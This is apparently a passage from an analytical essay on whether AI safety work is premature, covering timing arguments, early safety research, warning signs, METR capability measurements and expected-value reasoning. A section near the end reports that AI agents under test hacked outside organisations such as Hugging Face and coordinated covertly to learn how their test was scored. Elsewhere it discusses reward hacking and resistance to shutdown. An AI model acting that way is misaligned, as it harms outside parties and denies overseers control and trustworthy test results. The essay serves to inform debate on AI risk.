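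Self-improvement is also more useful when done early. People usually go to university early in their careers because that gives them more years to use what they learn. Organisations can improve themselves too. Ord imagines one that raises $10,000 a year and learns how to raise $1,000,000 a year. If it learns this ten years sooner, it has almost $10 million more to spend.

Ord uses "growth" to mean using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow much faster, since some recruits will recruit others, and he thinks an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours later. This growth stops once the people easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

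The last reason is serial depth, the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If protection against AI needs a long series of discoveries that each depend on the one before, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year won't produce it.

Serial depth is the only one of the four that directly favours doing specific research early, and it is the one Ord is least sure about. He knew of examples from business in which the steps that had to be done in order took a couple of years at most. If AI safety is like that, researchers could start quite late. Fundamental science may need a much longer sequence of steps, but it is hard to count them before the discovery has been made.

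He concludes that general capacity should come first and most specific research later. In 2014 he recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth. Money, political influence and skilled people can be moved to wherever they are needed, so nearsightedness reduces their value less. He thought it quite plausible that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Combined with his estimate for specific research, this means an hour of such work would be worth more than a hundred hours of early research on a particular mechanism. These figures are his judgements, and he says he would like to see quantitative models.

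He also makes exceptions. Some early research is needed to find out whether the danger is credible, and some can make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join. Recruiting alone doesn't make anyone safer, and a movement that never produces anything concrete will struggle to raise money or keep its members.

Ord and Littman disagree less than they seem to. Both doubt that anyone can design the right mechanism decades ahead, and Littman's "scoping out possibilities" is much the same as Ord's course setting. Premise 3 depends on the stronger claim that nothing worth doing can be done early, which neither of them has argued for.

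### What became of early safety research

By now it is possible to check some early research against what happened. Three lines of work from before 2018 had quite different fates.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues, describes a way to train an AI without writing down its objective. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The AI then learns by trial and error to do what the reward model scores highly, while the person keeps comparing new clips. This addresses the problem Russell describes, that nobody can list everything they care about. The comparisons were also cheap. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 of them took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

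The AIs in those experiments played Atari games and moved simulated robots. In 2020 a team that included Christiano used human feedback to train language models to summarise text, and in 2022 researchers at OpenAI used it to train them to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites all three papers as background. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself describes it as one of the ways people train language models, in which the model produces many outputs, humans rate them, and the system adjusts to favour the good ones.

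This is the best counterexample to the airbag comparison. The researchers designed a mechanism for controlling AI before chatbots of this kind existed, and the mechanism later worked on them. Each stage built on the one before, so the sequence took about five years, somewhat longer than Ord's examples from business.

It is less clear how much safer the method has made anyone. The method depends on people recognising a good answer, so it helps least when an AI knows more than its judges, the situation that worries Russell. It also made chatbots much easier to use and therefore to sell, which someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count against it.

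*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways a machine-learning system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might do damage on the way to its goal (side effects) or find a way to earn its reward without cleaning (reward hacking). Its owner might be unable to check its work often enough (scalable supervision). It might try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained (distributional shift).

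Researchers still use the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies its categories to systems that act on a user's behalf. Reward hacking has become a practical concern. In the 2026 tests, models attacked nearby infrastructure instead of solving a hard task, which is close to reward hacking.

However, naming a problem is easier than solving it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* gives the example of a robot that might knock over a vase. The world contains so many kinds of things a robot should not break that programmers are unlikely to be able to penalise breaking each one. Researchers have since built small simulated worlds that test whether an agent avoids irreversible damage. They have also developed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats its stated objective as incomplete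 evidence of what the designer wanted. According to the same paper, this method avoids side effects "to some degree".

Littman had only skimmed *Concrete Problems* when Kaufman asked him about it. He thought getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself because it would be useful straight away. He didn't think it would help with AGI, since nobody knew what AGI would look like. But if research is useful enough on present systems to justify the work, there is little reason to put it off, whether or not it helps with later ones.

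Other researchers studied the mathematics of ideal agents instead of real systems. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Theorists use such agents to find problems that more intelligence wouldn't fix. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys much of this work and begins with the question of why anyone should study AGI's safety before knowing whether AGI will ever exist.

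Some of this research was about making an agent accept correction and not resist being switched off, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Stuart Armstrong called corrigibility. In 2015, they tried to write goals that would make an ideal agent behave this way, and reported that none of their proposals met all their requirements. Max Harms, also at MIRI, has since developed a different approach in which corrigibility is the agent's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. Littman made a similar complaint in 2017.

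The theory also had some influence by another route. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal is sometimes false, for instance because a sensor has failed or the agent has tampered with it. An agent that sees only the reward can't reliably tell a false high score from a real one, but it can do better with several sources of information that can be checked against one another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan that builds on learning from human preferences, cites this result. Everitt and Leike, who had written his doctoral thesis on ideal agents, were among its authors. The mathematics may have been more useful as training for these researchers than for its theorems, which would fit Ord's view that skills keep their value better than specific results.

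We can't estimate how often early research succeeds from three examples. All three are well known, at least two of them because people found a use for them, and nobody studies what became of papers that had no influence. A fair test would be to take all the safety research from one year, say 2015, and count how much of it people still use.

We also can't tell what would have happened without this work. The 2017 preferences paper cites several earlier attempts to train agents from human ratings and choices, so someone else might have reached the same method a year or two later. This is one way Ord's imaginary researcher could have wasted her decade.

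The preferences method became useful in five years, much less than thirty, because its inventors worked with neural networks and the next generation of AI used them too. This is good evidence that studying today's systems helps people prepare for the next ones, but much weaker evidence that anyone can prepare for the systems of 2055. Nobody has yet been able to test any of this research on an AI that surpasses people at everything.

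### Slow work in 2026

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with his essay for Forethought. His median date for transformative AI was by then only twelve years away, but he thought people working on AI risk were probably neglecting projects that take five years or more. He listed founding a research field, starting an organisation, writing a book, finishing a doctorate, and rising through a large organisation or government. Most are examples of what he had called self-improvement and growth in 2014.

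Ord supports this with cases he knows. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now often meets people who say the book led them to work on these risks.

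These are Ord's own successes and a friend's, so they have the same selection problem as the research papers. A large field of AI governance also doesn't mean that AI is governed well. But hundreds of experts can't be trained in the year a government first wants them, so somebody had to start training them before the demand was obvious.

Ord gives a calculation for deciding when slow work is worth the risk. A book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. If the book is worthless when it comes too late, its expected value falls by 20%. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a loss of that size usually won't change the choice. A book that would do three times as much good as a quicker project is still 2.4 times as good after the reduction. Ord guesses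 that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

He has also become more favourable to direct work. AI safety and governance probably have fewer people working on them now than they will later, so each additional person can do more. In some cases, he writes, this matters more than the chance that AI will arrive before the work is finished. In 2014 he stressed that specific research done 25 to 35 years ahead would be poorly targeted. Research done twelve years ahead should be better targeted, though he still expects surprises. The leading companies, core technologies and governments may all be different by 2035, so he is wary of plans that depend on present details.

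This argument does not depend on AI arriving soon. The 20% reduction comes from the chance that AI will arrive within five years, and someone confident that it is thirty years away can ignore that chance. If AI is thirty years away, work on specific safety mechanisms may well be premature, but a book, a doctorate or a new research field is very unlikely to come too late.

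## Whether there will be warning in time

Even if protection against dangerous AI takes years to build, people could put the work off if they were sure to get a clear sign early enough. The second half of premise 3 relies on this. Oren Etzioni's well-known list of such signs appeared in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's replies.

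Etzioni wrote that when a canary, his term for a warning sign, collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and to identify lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he wrote, Ng was "entirely correct" in his comparison to overpopulation on Mars. Few people who make the too-early argument have been this specific about what would change their minds.

### The canaries in 2026

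One of the warning signs that Etzioni called canaries has clearly appeared. He said that a substantive conversation with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, on a rich topic would count as a canary, and the leading chatbots have been able to hold one for years. Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. To answer, it would have had to work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag, a kind of puzzle that researchers call a Winograd schema. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that before Etzioni named this canary, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had already raised the best machine score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%.

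Etzioni left the full Turing test off his list because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people identified it as the person 73% of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that human-level AI had arrived. Five minutes may be too short for a proper test, but few people raised that objection when no machine could pass.

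People disagree about whether self-driving cars already count as a warning sign. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, but only within set areas. Etzioni foresaw such limited self-driving cars. He wrote that they should go on the road once they reduced accidents, but that the warning would come only when AI could drive as well as a human. By that standard it has not come yet, though it seems to be getting closer.

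AI doctors are further off. Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of unexpected situations. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Google's system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients by text message, and specialists rated it above family doctors on most measures. The study tested the interview under favourable conditions and left out most of the rest of the job.

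The remaining canary, the first on Etzioni's list, is a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants independence does this when she decides to learn to drive, notices that her parallel parking is bad, practises it and works out that her angle was wrong. Etzioni said that machines did none of this and did only the last step of learning, the statistics.

The evidence on this canary is mixed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the set in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. But discovering the goal of a game someone else designed is easier than deciding what is worth learning. METR recently asked models to design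 new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

By Etzioni's own rule, then, the canaries have started dying and his defence of Ng no longer holds. A defender could answer that Etzioni called the list illustrative and that the dead canary was a poor choice. The critic on LessWrong had complained that Etzioni chose them all by intuition. *Artificial Canaries*, a 2024 book chapter, presents a prototype of a more systematic method. Experts say which advances would make which others possible, and the researchers draw the answers as a map with arrows. An advance with many arrows leading out of it is a good canary because it would make many others possible. The method still depends on the experts' view of how the field will develop, and the history of forecasting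 gives little reason to trust that view very far.

### How much time is ample

In early 2020, the critic agreed that most of Etzioni's canaries would be real signs, but disputed his claim that ample time would remain after they appeared. If AI that can do a doctor's job means that human-level AI is near, the critic argued, there can't also be ample time left. He compared waiting for the canaries to funding disease control only once a local outbreak has begun to spread, on the grounds that every pandemic starts with a local outbreak.

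Whether the time is ample depends on three lengths of time. A sign comes early enough only if

time from sign to danger > time to agree on what it means + lead time

Suppose a warning sign appears ten years before AI becomes dangerous, and protection takes eight years to develop. If people spend four years arguing about whether the sign means anything before starting work, the protection will be two years late.

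Chatbots that could hold a rich conversation became widely available at the end of 2022. Nearly four years later, most people think human-level AI hasn't arrived, so Etzioni was right that a warning sign could appear years in advance. But the work he expected people to do in that time is only partly done. Developers have written down some red lines, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, although these are self-imposed. Theorists still haven't agreed on a design for an advanced AI that would reliably let people switch it off.

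Some preparation may happen without anybody planning it. *new article from oren etzioni*, a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies can't put driverless cars and AI doctors into wide use without first solving limited versions of AI safety, though those solutions might not work on more general systems. Other work is useful only if it is done before a warning sign appears. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of finding out which of several research paths would lead to AI that people can control. By the time the sign appears, the field may already have taken one of those paths.

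### Smoke and fire alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10%. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built an argument on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks people stay in the room because they don't want to look frightened, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a real fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so they can all leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky argued that no advance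 in AI would have this effect before human-level AI arrived, so people waiting until it was respectable to worry would still be waiting when it was too late.

He also answered people who say they would rather wait because nobody can do useful work yet. He pointed to papers that described such work, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and wrote that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they fear wasting effort. That may be true of many people, but Littman's doubts could still be correct even if embarrassment is what keeps people from acting.

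Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it is wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stay where they are even though an alarm is also ringing. She thinks real alarms work partly by waking people, partly by making an unbearable noise, and partly by giving nervous people something to cite besides their own fear. In dormitories and schools, they also work because someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

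More importantly, Grace doesn't think people need an alarm to respond to a danger. Usually someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and concern grows. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. The US National Academy of Sciences then backed them in 1976, and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few scientists, whom others opposed until the end. The closest thing to an alarm she can think of is the bombing of Hiroshima, but Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

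Most of her examples are risks that people did respond to, so they don't show how often this process is too slow. She admits that it isn't obviously adequate for AI. Neither her view nor Yudkowsky's supports waiting until everybody agrees, but hers leaves room for people to read the evidence as it comes in and correct for their wish to look calm. On his view, there is little point in watching for a decisive sign.

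Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone can write a rule for other people to follow years before an emergency without looking frightened. The thresholds in AI companies' safety rules are alarms of this kind, and one has gone off. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The weakness of these alarms is that companies can change their own, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

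### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measure of how close AI is getting to human level is the 50% time horizon, from METR, the group that investigated AI's effect on research at Anthropic. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

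METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

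1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 94% chance at a one-hour task, 80% at four hours, 50% at 16 and 20% at 64.

In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, about 270 times as long. That is eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

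METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Testers need many tasks that a model usually fails to find where its success rate crosses 50%, and the set has few that are long enough. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also matter more for the longest tasks. METR is most likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest estimated times, so a model that solves them looks better than it is. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

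Even estimates well below 16 hours have changed. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes with the larger set of tasks in January. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fell in the easy stretch. The steady line on METR's chart is partly an accident of the scale, but the recent part of the rise is no less impressive, because it came after the easy stretch.

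AI has saturated other tests as well. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. Still, a mathematician who planned to start worrying when AI scored 50% would have had less than fourteen months between the test's launch and its saturation.

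METR replaced its set of test tasks in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work takes judgment. They failed to design useful tests and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

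### Research has sped up less than the tests suggest

METR's tasks are better defined than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the human times start without knowing the project, as a new employee would, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. A horizon of 16 hours could therefore equal less than two hours of that person's work.

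OpenAI's internal figures are roughly what this would predict. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

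Naam thinks the gap is too large for this explanation, at least for reliable work, because he found a more than thirtyfold difference, well beyond a factor of ten. He could be right about reliable work even while success at the 50% level improves quickly, because a system can go from usually failing to sometimes succeeding without becoming dependable.

People who use AI at work also seem to overestimate how much it speeds up the whole company. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. But METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only about doubled in speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making one person more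 productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A survey at OpenAI also gives a much lower figure. Researchers said what share of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is probably too low, because people don't like trading away their colleagues. But with a twelvefold gain, a team could lose nine-tenths of its members and still get more done than the full team would without agents.

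A doubling of a leading company's pace would still be a serious sign, but people have not agreed on what it shows. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both Kokotajlo, who wrote after METR's report that he was "scared, sad, and angry", and a sceptic, who objected that the report "is missing too much". In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

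Yudkowsky could fairly count this as a successful prediction. But Mother Jones also reports that some observers who were once more sceptical have partly changed their minds, which is the gradual escalation Grace described.

The sceptic's complaint has some force. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. The speed-up also came partly from models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders couldn't test them. A warning sign can now appear inside a company months before anyone else hears about it.

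### Agents that broke out of their tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

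Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The earliest break-in happened in April, at least three months before the public learned of it. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation that touched no real systems. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Sol did worse than Astra, which never attacked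 the nearby infrastructure. The tests differ, but the contrast makes Astra's perfect score at OpenAI much less reassuring, because a model can stop misbehaving in a test that its developer built after an accident and still misbehave in someone else's.

People responded to the incidents fairly quickly. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after July. Both companies paused some work. A US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Amodei called on all the leading developers to slow down, and several agreed, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

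These incidents can be seen as ordinary security failures. The companies had told the agents to hack and had not contained them properly. A badly contained computer worm also spreads to machines its author never meant it to reach, and nobody calls that a new and alarming loss of human control. On this view, which is close to Ng's, the remedy is better containment, and the incidents are not a sign that superintelligence is approaching.

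But a worm only does what its author programmed it to do. The agents at OpenAI found a target that nobody had given them, and hundreds of them worked together on it for a purpose that no person had set. Closing a security hole stops a worm that depends on it, but an agent may look for another. The British result is also evidence against blaming everything on weak containment, because the failure there was the attack on forbidden targets.

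These seem to be real but limited warnings about loss of control. They show that present systems sometimes pursue a task past the limits people set and that a developer may be slow to notice, but not that a system could keep people from regaining control. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents were doing, but it did not then have to regain control from a superintelligence.

### The evidence dilemma

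The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice governments face here the "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes, or too late to prevent it.

How bad the dilemma is depends on the size of the first accident. If a law in 2025 had required companies to isolate agents during hacking tests, many people would have thought it addressed a problem that didn't exist. By August 2026 the problem was obvious, and the damage so far was limited. For dangers like this, waiting for proof does some harm but leaves time to recover, much as it did with airliners. But if the first clear proof of a danger is a system that people can't switch off, that proof comes too late to help, and the only evidence available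 in time is ambiguous.

The report describes two ways to ease the choice. The first is for a government or company to decide now what it will do if a particular sign appears, so that the argument is settled before the burden begins. This is Grace's built alarm again, and it means that an estimate of whether there is ample time no longer has to allow for years of dispute. It also suits someone who thinks the danger is far off, since a rule that never triggers imposes little burden. The second is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it, so that missing evidence delays the developer rather than the protection. This imposes a greater burden if the danger is imaginary. The requirement also needs to cover testing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

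Both depend on someone outside the company being able to see the evidence. Mother Jones points out that companies currently decide how much access to give groups like METR. Anthropic has offered six METR staff access much like an employee's. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anyone who plans to wait for clear signs has more reason than most to support such a law, because without it the developer may be the only one who sees them.

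## Small chances of very large harm

A small chance of harm can be worth acting on if the loss would be large enough and guarding against it doesn't take too much money or effort. People insure their houses, for example, even though the houses will almost certainly never burn down. So even if there is only a small chance that dangerous AI will arrive early and with little warning, it may still be worth preparing for.

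Expected value is the usual way to weigh the probability of a harm together with its size. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is £3, so it is worth buying for £2 but not for £5.

Here is the same calculation for AI, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone if it does. The chance of both is 0.25%, or one in 400. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 20 million expected deaths. This is an average over outcomes, since in this example AI kills either nobody or everybody. A programme that cut the risk by a hundredth, from 0.25% to 0.2475%, would save 200,000 lives on average.

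The person in this example thinks human-level AI almost certainly won't arrive within ten years and would probably be harmless if it did. Even so, saving 200,000 lives another way would be expensive. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria. At that price, saving 200,000 people would cost $1 billion, so the AI programme would be a better buy than bed nets if it cost less than that.

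The result changes a great deal with smaller chances, also invented:

| Chance AI arrives within ten years | Chance it then kills everyone | Expected deaths | Lives saved by cutting the risk by a hundredth | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20 million | 200,000 | $1 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | 8,000 | $40 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 80 | $400,000 |
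| One in a million | One in a million | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 40 cents |

Even in the first row, nobody can measure whether a programme cuts the risk by a hundredth. But the first row leaves some room for error, because the programme would still save 20,000 lives if one of the 5% figures should have been 0.5%. In the last row, nobody could tell whether the chance was one in a million or one in a billion, because showing the difference would take a record of millions of similar forecasts.

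At those odds the programme isn't worth a dollar unless we also count people who haven't been born. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people. At the odds in the last row, the expected loss is 100 of those lives, and the programme saves one in expectation. If humanity might also settle some of the 250 billion stars in the galaxy, the number of lives can be made almost as large as anyone likes. Unlike the case for acting in the first row, this one multiplies a probability by a population when nobody can check either. It also assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist, which some people reject.

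### Preparing for the less likely date

People who think AI will probably arrive late tend to assume that safety researchers should plan for a late arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this may be a mistake. He assumes that AI safety work is valuable and asks how to divide it between a "soon" case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and a "later" case, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He leaves out anything beyond that.

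The value of one more year of a researcher's work on either case is the chance that the case happens multiplied by the chance that the extra year turns failure into success. To estimate the second chance, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. It might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000. Each doubling of the total work should then add about the same chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

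He also allows for nearsightedness, which makes work on a distant problem less well aimed. The value of work for the soon case, divided by the value of work for the later case, is then

(*p*soon / *p*later) × (*n*soon / *n*later) × (*r*later / *r*soon)

where *p* is the chance of each case, *n* is how well aimed today's work on it is, and *r* is all the work it will have received by the time people need a solution. The last ratio is the other way up because one more unit adds less when other people have done more.

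Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How well aimed, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work for an early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work for a late one, even though the median researcher thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

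The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite. Work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially until AI arrives, and anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the final total. Since success depends on doublings, an extra 1% is worth the same at any date. The value of one more unit therefore depends on the percentage it adds to the work already done. The later case had received three times as much work, so one more unit adds a percentage three times as large to the soon case. This changes the ratio from 0.22 to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work for a soon one.

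The models disagree because they treat the decades before a late arrival differently. In the first, ten times as much work is eventually done if AI arrives late as if it arrives soon, so this year's work becomes a small part of the total. In the second, this year's work grows along with the total, so the extra decades don't reduce its share. A study of one safety mechanism is probably more like the first model, and recruiting researchers is more like the second. Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

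Several recent forecasts make the arrival of human-level AI within 20 years more likely than not. Suppose we change only the ratio of the probability of early arrival to that of late arrival. Work for an early arrival is then worth 15 times that ratio as much as work for a late one in the first model, and 3 times that ratio in the second. It is worth more than work for a late arrival in the first model if the ratio is above one fifteenth, and in both models if it is above one third. If early arrival is now twice as likely as late arrival, work for it is worth 30 times as much in the first model and 6 times as much in the second.

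But the other ratios have probably changed too. Many more people now study systems like those an early arrival would involve. If the soon case has received three times as much work as the later one, instead of a third as much, the second model gives 2 × ⅓, or 0.67, almost exactly its 2015 result.

These results are rough. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the assumption about doublings matters a lot. If every unit of work did the same amount of good regardless of how much others had done, the factor of 10 would disappear and the first model would give 0.33. Work to prepare for an early arrival would be useless if AI arrived before anyone could finish a protection.

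He concludes only that neither kind of work is likely to be hundreds of times better than the other. This shows that "AI is probably far off" doesn't justify preparing only for a distant arrival. It doesn't show that either kind of work is better than buying bed nets, because the model doesn't include that comparison.

Cotton-Barratt also suspects that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dates because they don't want to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time, even if preparing was sensible.

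### The mugger's offer

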